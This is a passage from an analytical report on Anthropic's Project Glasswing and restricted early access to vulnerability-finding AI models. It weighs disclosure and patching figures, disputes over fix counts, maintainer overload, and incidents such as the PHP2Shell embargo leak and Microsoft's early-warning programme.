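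The usual measures also miss much of the n-day danger because they count only the first attack on each flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a patch existed, and three more began using it after the patch came out in July. Mandiant's average counts the flaw once, as a zero-day, and leaves out the later groups, which prompt patching could have stopped. Similarly, North Korean attackers were the first to use a flaw in Adobe Flash, Russian attackers followed within eight days of its disclosure, and criminals were using it within about a month.

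Counting public exploits instead would mean including some that do not work or are misleading. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and coverage of same-year flaws grew by 16.5%. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which had these faults.

A better study would follow every fix, including those that attackers ignore. For each one, researchers would record when the fix first became visible, when an update shipped and when each group of attackers first used the flaw afterwards. They would then compare the share of flaws exploited within, say, 30 days of the fix becoming visible. They would need to follow every fix for the same length of time and use the same attack sensors throughout, so that better detection didn't look like faster exploitation. They should also note when a working exploit became public, because attackers can copy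 one without studying the patch.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* used part of this design. It followed flaws published in 2019 until mid-2020 and compared when they were exploited with when hundreds of organisations fixed them. Repeating this each month would show whether exploitation sped up after a particular model was released, though other changes around the same time could be the cause.

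Such a study could probably detect a large change across all software fairly soon, because VulnCheck sees about 200 early exploitations every six months. Detecting a change in browsers would take much longer. VulnCheck recorded only eight newly exploited browser flaws in 2025, or about two a quarter, and a rise from two to four could easily be chance. A change would be easier to detect in network edge devices, where it recorded 191 flaws.

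## What early access has found and fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 629. The companies in Project Glasswing have found far more in their own software, but outsiders can check very little of that.

### From suspected flaw to patch

Glasswing partners mostly scan their own products. Anthropic itself scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

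| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Reported in total, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model finds and no one has looked at yet. Six outside firms try to reproduce candidates, decide whether they are real and how serious, and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, partly because some maintainers ask for them. Nearly two thirds of the reported flaws were sent this way, and some of those may be false alarms.

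Human review is slow, and the firms had examined only 17% of the candidates. They had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of the unreported flaws were already known, and some are in code that maintainers won't fix. But Anthropic acknowledges that many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Patching is slow too. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted figures showing that, as of 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects. The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458, because Anthropic added about 3,500 reports while maintainers added only 532 patches.

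Maintainers have probably fixed somewhat more than 629 flaws, because some fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic may not notice. But "patched" means only that the project has released a fix, and makers of products that contain the code may not have passed it on to their users yet.

### An average of two weeks

In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average presumably covers just those 75, since the other 455 had no patch date. The average therefore doesn't show that most fixes would ship early in a head start of several months.

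Such an average can be far too low. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic reports 100 flaws on the same day. After 45 days, maintainers have patched 14 of them, in two weeks on average, and 86 are still open. The average wait across all 100 is already 41 days, and it rises each day that flaws stay open. A flaw that takes six months to patch is missing from Anthropic's average for those six months, so in the first weeks of a programme the average can only include quick fixes.

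The November totals give a better idea of the delay. By November, maintainers had known about every flaw in the May total for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 967 (61%) would still have been unpatched. Some of the May reports may have been repeats, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals. If a fifth were repeats, about half of the remaining flaws would still have been unpatched.

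So half of the flaws in this group took at least five months to fix, and probably longer, since some of the 629 patches must have been for later reports. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 in late August, before users had patches for most of these flaws. These totals include flaws of every severity, and maintainers may well fix serious ones sooner.

### What the partners found

Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, or about a quarter, had so far received a high or critical severity rating.

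The partner figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would be right if about a fifth of the partners took part and the rest did equally well. But companies with impressive results probably have more to gain from taking part, so the estimate could easily be too high. The 129,000 flaws are also ones that partners have verified, and they may have fixed far fewer.

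Mozilla's result is more useful because it includes the fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have put more effort into the second search, so the better model may not account for the whole increase. Mozilla fixed nearly half as many flaws in this one version of Firefox as the maintainers of 680 open-source projects had fixed by November. It could check the findings itself, change its own code and ship the fixes to users who update quickly.

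Some partners can fix bugs without their users installing anything. Cloudflare, which runs servers that carry a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems by May, 400 of them serious. When Cloudflare repairs its own servers, its customers are protected at once, and it doesn't have to publish a patch that attackers could study. The 129,000 probably include many flaws like these, for which early access has almost no drawback.

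Companies can also fix many flaws in their own code without a restricted model. In three weeks, Anthropic's enterprise customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic found. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

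### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes a ledger that lets people verify its claims about flaws in open-source software later, without revealing unfixed flaws now. Each of its 7,349 entries contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

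A matching hash shows that Anthropic had written those details by the time it posted the entry. It doesn't show that the flaw was real or that it mattered, and the commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. About two months into Glasswing, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries. It called for public access to AI developers' data on such experiments.

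Outsiders can now see more of the findings, because by November the dashboard listed nearly 100 of their 230 assigned CVEs by name. One of the named CVEs is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Anyone can look at that flaw and its fix and judge whether it was serious.

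Nothing similar exists for the partners. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix flaws in their own software, those flaws never appear in the ledger. Outsiders cannot verify the 129,000 figure.

In June, Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that there was "something fishy about the data", partly because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. He also disliked having to trust Anthropic without details. The shortage of reviewers and maintainers now explains most of the missing patches, so the open-source figures look less strange. His complaint about details still applies to the partners' results.

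Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, though he gave no data. Findings from curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data, partly support him. The security company Aisle had used its own AI tools to find the flaws behind 35 of curl's published CVEs, more than anyone else. A Mythos scan in May found one minor flaw. But Aisle's engineers had been working on curl for about a year, and Mozilla's results with two Claude models favour Mythos.

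### The dispute over 217 fixes

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck called Glasswing's results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck contrasted the project's 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, then reported the 217 figure as the project's achievement over seven months.

The dashboard, updated the same day as the ledger, counts 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen compared the two and found that the ledger lists 217 of those 629 as "fixed". Anthropic waits 45 days before publishing details, so recent patches may explain some of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. In early September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. The 45 days for those 421 patches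 had passed by 2 November, yet the ledger still listed only 217 flaws as fixed.

The ledger therefore either is out of date or uses stricter criteria than the dashboard. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months is true of the ledger, but the dashboard total rose by 208. VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low, because vendors usually publish a CVE when they have a fix.

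The fix rate depends even more on the choice of denominator. VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, while 629 patches are 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Measuring fixes against all candidates is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Many candidates may also be false alarms or repeats.

Ignoring candidates entirely would make the programme look more successful than it is, though. An attacker with an equal model can find the real flaws among them, whether or not Anthropic has reviewed them. More than 25,000 candidates have had no outside review and haven't reached a maintainer. If half of those are real and distinct, Anthropic's models have found more than 12,000 flaws that nobody has begun to fix.

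In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck is wrong to take the 1,654 duplicates it counts as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic lists flaws that were already known under "withdrawn", a category of 419 entries that also includes retracted and edited reports. The number of duplicates jumped from two in September because Anthropic had cleaned up its records.

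The clean-up doesn't make Anthropic look good either, because it had already sent many of these duplicates to maintainers. In October, according to Cornelißen, Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports sent to projects. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. Maintainers had therefore received well over a thousand reports that were duplicates or that Anthropic later withdrew.

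### How often others find the same flaw

The ledger offers only hints about how often attackers would have found the flaws anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, at a time when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. In a separate test of 97 serious findings, 11 were real flaws that duplicated a known issue or another finding, so at most about 11% were rediscoveries.

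Both figures are within the range of the 2017 studies. Like those studies, they miss flaws that attackers find and keep secret, and they cover only a few months. The true rate could be far higher, especially now that attackers can download models about as strong as Mythos.

Anthropic's duplicates of its own findings may be more informative here. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger, which suggests that repeated scans often find the same bugs. An attacker using a similar model would presumably find many of them too. The share of duplicates is only a rough guide, because a single scan can also produce duplicates when one bug causes two different crashes.

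### Whether the findings are serious

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 credited CVEs, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. At the overall rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six, so two is low but could be due to chance. Many of the CVEs are also new (VulnCheck's list grew from about 300 in late September to 442 in early November), and attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication.

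Few of these fixes have led to known attacks, which is mildly reassuring about the risk from patches. It is much weaker evidence that the flaws were harmless, because an attacker who had found the wolfSSL flaw first would have had a powerful zero-day.

VulnCheck also points out that the 442 are only about 0.5% of the CVEs published this year. That share excludes nearly everything partners find in their own products, and it counts a flaw in an obscure add-on the same as one in wolfSSL.

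Its doubts about quality are more convincing. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed. It also includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

Maintainers also tended to give lower severity ratings than Claude. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, and each rated about three quarters of the flaws high or critical. But in the cases that Garrity could compare in September, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in practice, though those who are busy volunteers also have a reason to choose a lower rating.

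Everyone who supplies numbers in this dispute has something to sell. Anthropic sells access to the models and is preparing to sell shares. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and how attackers use them, and Garrity's September post ends with an advertisement for it. Cornelißen runs a small AI bug-finding service and argues for careful checking, which the service offers. He reports that the service found 120 flaws in 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

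He credits the checking for that rate. The checking may well help, but so might the choice of projects. The number of flaws reported per project doesn't alone explain the difference, because his service reported eight and Anthropic about seven and a half.

### Maintainers at their limit

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, describes the problem from the maintainers' side in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of code in the spring, and the report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's maintainers decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real but minor vulnerability.

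The main difficulty now is handling accurate reports rather than false ones. In his autumn posts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that nonsense from AI tools has almost disappeared since spring 2026. Curl has instead received hundreds of mostly accurate reports in the last few months, all of which involved AI. These take longer to deal with than obviously false reports because someone has to understand each one, judge it and usually write a fix. AI-written reports are also very long.

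Anthropic could not review its findings fast enough, so it let maintainers do more of the checking. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, which scans projects that sign up, free of charge, and sends them the results without human review. At the time, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to review only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

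The scanner should let maintainers hear about flaws sooner. But a project with too few people to handle reviewed reports would be even worse off with unreviewed ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. These are presumably the projects with the most staff or money, so the neglected ones that need help most will get less from it.

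Anthropic takes some pressure off the projects that join. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that unreviewed findings carry no 90-day disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding, the 90 days may start then. This is fairer to volunteers, but a real flaw may stay open longer.

Anthropic had professional testers check 97 serious findings in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can confirm a flaw right away when the report includes a working exploit.

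Curl had a different experience. On 5 November the scanner sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 low and one medium. Curl's maintainers classified them as follows.

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

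91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That explains much of the argument over accuracy, since Anthropic can be right that its models find real bugs while maintainers are right that most of those bugs aren't security problems. Curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. The 97 findings in Anthropic's test were all rated serious, so a higher share of them should have been vulnerabilities.

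The 45 reports helped curl a good deal, but its maintainers spent days on them. When Stenberg wrote his account, 11 of the bugs still had no fix. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

The same scanner had found a much worse flaw in September. Under rare conditions, an attacker who controlled a server could take over a program that was uploading data to it with curl. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A maintainer who ignored the scanner because of its trivial reports would have missed this flaw.

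Overload has already changed how curl handles flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help to assess and fix them. Only high and critical flaws stay private, and more than 90% of past reports were less serious. Attackers can now read about most curl flaws before a fix exists, so the danger starts before a patch is published. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time, but sees no alternative.

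### More patches to study

Large software makers are also publishing far more fixes. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Mozilla. The monthly total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was roughly 490.

Early access probably caused some of this increase, but the count doesn't show how much. Better public models were available by then, and Epoch notes that more people may have started looking for bugs. The count includes only published flaws, so it leaves out those that partners have found but not yet disclosed.

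The number of serious CVEs in June and July was about 3,000 higher than it would have been in two months at the old record. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the extra CVEs, as with CVEs in general, that adds about 40 exploited flaws. Attackers would have found and exploited some of those on their own anyway. But organisations have to deal with all 3,000, because they can't tell in advance which ones attackers will exploit.

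Defenders study patches too. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who search each new set of curl fixes for similar mistakes and for anything the fix missed. When one of them reports a related flaw, curl's developers can fix that as well. But a single attacker can run the same search and keep the flaw secret.

For browsers, a large batch of early fixes is probably worth the risk. Suppose a Firefox fix waits a week for the next update, attackers need a day to build an exploit, and half of the users who still lack the fix install it every four days. The average user is then exposed for about 12 days. If attackers found the flaw first and used it for 30 days before Mozilla noticed and rushed out a fix, the average user would be exposed for about 36 days. Fixing early thus reduces total exposure if attackers would otherwise have found more than about a third of the flaws. GLM-5.3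 repeatedly succeeded with one unpublished flaw, so a one-in-three chance that attackers would have found a given flaw seems plausible for many of the 271, though nobody has measured it.

Most of the open-source flaws, however, have no patch, so attackers have learned little from Anthropic's scans of these projects and users have gained little protection. The harm that critics fear from early patches would become more likely if maintainers quickly cleared the backlog. With 4,458 reported flaws still open, clearing it within six months would mean publishing about 25 patches a day, compared with just over three a day since May.

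Faster patching would still be worthwhile where users update quickly, but it is harder to justify for code that other companies build into their products. Curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in cars, printers and medical devices, and many will get a fix only if the manufacturer sends one.

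## Incidents and earlier schemes for warning defenders first

Microsoft was giving chosen defenders early warning of vulnerabilities more than 17 years before Anthropic started Project Glasswing. Microsoft shares details of individual flaws, not an AI model, but it has faced the same difficulty, because anyone who can use those details to block an attack can also use them to build one, or leak them to someone who will.

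### Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program began in October 2008. Its members make antivirus software, firewalls and other products that detect attacks. Under a confidentiality agreement, Microsoft sends them technical details of the flaws that each monthly batch of patches fixes. Most members get the details about a day before the patches come out, and a more closely vetted group gets them earlier. Members use the time to write detection rules, which their products can apply as soon as the patches are released.

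This gives some protection to organisations that patch slowly. A company that takes six weeks to test a Windows update can use firewall rules to block known attacks on the flaw from the first day. The rules aren't as good as the patch, because an attacker may find a way to exploit the flaw that the rules don't cover.

The best-known leak came in 2012. On 13 March Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that crashed unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his confidential report in the code. In May Microsoft expelled the Chinese firewall maker Hangzhou DPTech Technologies from its early-warning scheme for breaking the confidentiality agreement.

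The code came out after the patch, so it gave attackers a shortcut rather than a zero-day. In 2012 that could have saved a skilled person days of work, but it would save much less now that AI models can do the same work in hours. A leak before the patch is as valuable to attackers as ever, because users have no fix to install.

Microsoft had to consider that possibility in July 2025, when attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint server software. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, said members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft traced the first attempted attacks to 7 July and released patches on 8 July. Attackers soon got around those patches, and Microsoft issued emergency updates later that month.

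The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in May, so outsiders knew there was an exploitable flaw to look for. The incomplete patches also explain much of the damage, even if nothing leaked.

In August 2025 Microsoft cut back what it sends to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description instead of proof-of-concept code, and only when the patches come out. Vetting a company's staff can't prevent this reporting, because even an honest company may have to obey its government.

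A long membership list makes a leak more likely even if every member is fairly trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that each member had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 100 members and 87% with 200, the size of Glasswing in June.

A Glasswing member can leak its findings but can't copy the model while it runs on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic can close an account if it discovers misuse. However, a thief with a stolen login could use the model to help find flaws in any software until someone notices, whereas the details of one flaw lose most of their value once users install the patch.

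### Two of Claude's findings that attackers used

One of the two exploited flaws credited to Anthropic, CVE-2026-26980 in the publishing software Ghost, let outsiders insert their own commands into a site's database queries. Ghost's developers released a fix in February 2026, which gave site owners roughly three months to update before attacks were reported in May.

Slow installation of the fix therefore seems to have been the deciding factor in the Ghost attacks. The fix predates Glasswing, which began in April, so a restricted release can't have caused them. Attackers also didn't need to build exploits quickly, because one who took a month to work from the patch would still have found plenty of unpatched sites.

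The other flaw, CVE-2026-61500 in the file server Rejetto HFS, allowed an attacker to forge a login session, and attacks were in the news by early October. The Hacker News names both flaws but gives no patch dates, so readers can't tell from its account whether attackers learned of the Rejetto flaw from the patch or already knew about it.

Both programs are convenient targets because they accept connections from anyone on the internet. Attackers ignored most of the other flaws credited to Anthropic, including some rated more severe, so a severity rating is a poor guide to which patches attackers will study. When VulnCheck's list had 300 entries in September, 39 were rated critical, and at least 37 of those had no known attacks.

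### When a rumour is enough

The maintainers of cohttp, a library for building web servers and clients in the OCaml programming language, had much less time than Ghost's users. In August, developers shared a security fix publicly for discussion. Such discussions normally take a few days, and Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and OCaml maintainer, considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But he reported that within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving probes for the type of flaw that the fix addressed (quoted in Willison, 2026). The repaired version reportedly came out six days later.

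He concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. That is plausible, but the flaw was of a common type that bots constantly test websites for, so some of the probes could have been a coincidence. The account also includes no successful attack.

Madhavapeddy then tested how much an attacker would need to know. He reported that his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could therefore have used the flaw well before users had a patch.

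Madhavapeddy apparently did this without a restricted model. A reader commenting on Schneier's post reports that he was using his own Claude subscription and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had asked Project Glasswing to give the OCaml team access. A restriction on Mythos wouldn't have stopped an attacker with the same tools from doing the same. The exposure came from the public discussion of the fix, which began six days before any user could install the repaired version.

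The probes may also be a sign that attackers are becoming less selective, because few of them would previously have studied a fix to an OCaml library by hand.

A fix for one product can also reveal flaws in others. A June message on the oss-sec mailing list describes researchers who turned a fix in one piece of web-server software into a working exploit, then found that Microsoft's IIS server, Envoy and Pingora were also vulnerable. They told the maintainers but published their write-up before every product had a patch, because they thought attackers could now turn a code change into an exploit very quickly. Users at least learned how to protect themselves in the meantime. The flaw exhausted a server's memory, so the main danger was an outage, not theft.

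### How word of PHP2Shell got out

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, known as PHP2Shell, could, under the right conditions, let someone run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) admits that a developer found the first signs of one of them in 2024, when nobody knew of a practical attack. The security team had several possible fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months.

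AI-assisted audits made the danger clear. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says later reports established the full impact. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it.

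The fix then became the Foundation's top security priority, so programmes that gave defenders strong tools early probably did much to end the delay. They also provide some evidence about rediscovery, since three teams reported the same fault within two weeks. That overlap is less surprising because all three were examining PHP at about the same time.

The patches took another ten weeks. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, explained in an interview (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*) that PHP publishes source code, which most users get through third parties. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors had to prepare their own versions, and the team helped with fixes for releases that PHP no longer supports. The team also worked with firewall providers such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that hadn't yet updated.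 This arrangement was much like Microsoft's programme, but it was set up for a single emergency.

Close to 100 vendors eventually worked under the embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws secret until release day. The embargo failed in its last few days. The times below are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | The software supplier Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
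| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Date of the earliest proof-of-concept code that Amazon found |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases its patches, a day earlier than planned |

The leak seems to have been more careless than malicious. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible didn't know about the disclosure restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and that the Foundation said the video sped up work on exploits.

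Chainguard's experience suggests that even a much smaller leak would have been dangerous. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day, and some of its findings matched. Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy this was, because he later used it to justify breaking the embargo. Still, his account fits Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp.

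Lorenc's other reasons were that much about the fixes was already public and that security vendors had confirmed attacks. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) quotes a reply from Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, that "there were no confirmed exploits", only people probing. Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the others. Barnes thinks Chainguard made a bad decision, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ends whenever someone probes is worthless.

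Chainguard's release gave attackers more than six hours to study the fix while most users still had nothing to install. This was a serious risk, since GPT-5.6 averaged about two hours per attempt in the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues. But proof-of-concept code was already circulating before Chainguard acted, and no successful attack is known to have occurred during those six hours, so the early release apparently did little harm.

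The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's statement that the attempt came through a commercial anonymising service and that nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaw. Someone in the embargo group may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, treats the attempt as the start of exploitation, but Amazon didn't know whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

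### Many attempts and few known victims

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, but most of it achieved nothing. On 23 October dozens of experts said they knew of no successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Sophos, a security company, had reported one and then withdrawn the report. Palo Alto Networks also retracted a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency.

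Dusch checked several apparent exploits that people were sharing on social media and found that they worked only on specially modified copies of PHP.

The first good evidence of successful exploitation came from decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins recorded by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had configured the decoys to make the attack easier, so the result proves that exploitation was possible but not that it would work on most servers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on the company's sensors by 28 October and only two successes, both from the same address.

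On 25 October the security firm Dream found evidence that attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Dream described the campaign as apparently Chinese and AI-assisted. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with an operating system exploit. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The two counts may cover almost the same machines, but the difference is unexplained.

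Dream's discovery came four days after the patches. Qualys measured a 15-day half-life for attacked flaws on company systems, and at that rate about 83% of machines would still have been unpatched. Owners probably moved faster during such a well-publicised emergency, but even a company that patched fairly quickly could have been too late. If most of the machines were firewalls, as Corvin reports, their owners may also have had to wait for the manufacturer's update.

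Attackers had many other unpatched machines to target. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, or 15%, reported versions that PHP no longer supported. Only 85,000, under 2%, reported the newest versions available before the emergency. These shares are rough because servers can hide their version and distributors sometimes add fixes without changing the version number. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

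Slow installation left many targets, but mass break-ins didn't follow. One explanation is that the exploit was unreliable on busy servers, because it needed a series of requests to reach the same part of the server and other visitors' traffic interfered. Large hosting companies also helped. DreamHost, for example, quickly updated its whole network, which protected customers who might never have installed the patch themselves. Firewall rules presumably blocked some attacks too.

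Trail of Bits reportedly built a better exploit, which worked on ordinary servers with standard protections switched on, and kept it private. Wiz also said that some partners had shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets, while it had found no public exploit that did. So for at least the first week, defenders seem to have had better exploits than most attackers did. Restricted access to strong models may have contributed, but so may the skill of the people involved. Attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two months by then, so the lack of mass attacks suggests that a capable model isn't always enough.

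*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Users who had updated promptly in October may therefore have remained exposed for another four weeks, while attackers could study the October patches for places the developers had missed. Dusch had warned of this problem because the same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP's code.

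In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The predictions of widespread break-ins were wrong, at least for the first weeks. But taking a website offline for a few hours was a reasonable precaution on 21 October, when nobody outside a small group could tell how reliable the exploits were. The precautions may also be part of the reason there were no mass attacks, so the lack of attacks doesn't show whether the industry overreacted.

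For PHP, early access helped defenders learn how dangerous an old flaw was and fix it before any confirmed attack. The leak gave distributors one day less to prepare and gave attackers useful hints. The known break-ins were apparently few, and slow installation of the fix probably made them possible. But leaving the flaw alone would have been a poor alternative, since several teams found it within weeks, and Chainguard found it in one night from a hint.

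### A tool for turning patches into exploits

These cases don't show how the attackers built their exploits. A discovery by Google is more direct evidence that attackers want to automate the work. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. Such a framework connects a model to other software so that the model can carry out a series of steps without someone directing each one.

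This discovery makes it much harder to dismiss the experiments by Xiao, Ament and their colleagues as something only researchers would try. But it is evidence of what the framework was designed to do, and doesn't establish that the framework produced a reliable exploit or that anyone used one to break into a victim's computer. Even a working tool might fail on most patches, as the best models did in the experiments.

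The policy implications depend on whether the model behind the framework is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model could look for attackers using it through stolen or fraudulent accounts and cut them off, but nobody could cut off attackers running an open-weight model.

### Attacks that never happened

Incident records make early fixes look more harmful than they are, because prevented attacks leave no record. Suppose defenders fix 1,000 flaws early, including 200 that attackers would otherwise have found and used as zero-days. Attackers then study the patches and use 20 of the flaws against people who haven't updated. News reports would cover those 20 incidents but not the 200 that the fixes prevented.

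Other gaps in the record make the danger look smaller. Amazon noticed the 17 October attempt only because the attacker happened to target a decoy. A spy agency that used the same flaw once, against a chosen target, might have gone unnoticed. If a member of Microsoft's programme secretly passed details to such an agency, no code would appear on a public website for the discoverer to recognise.

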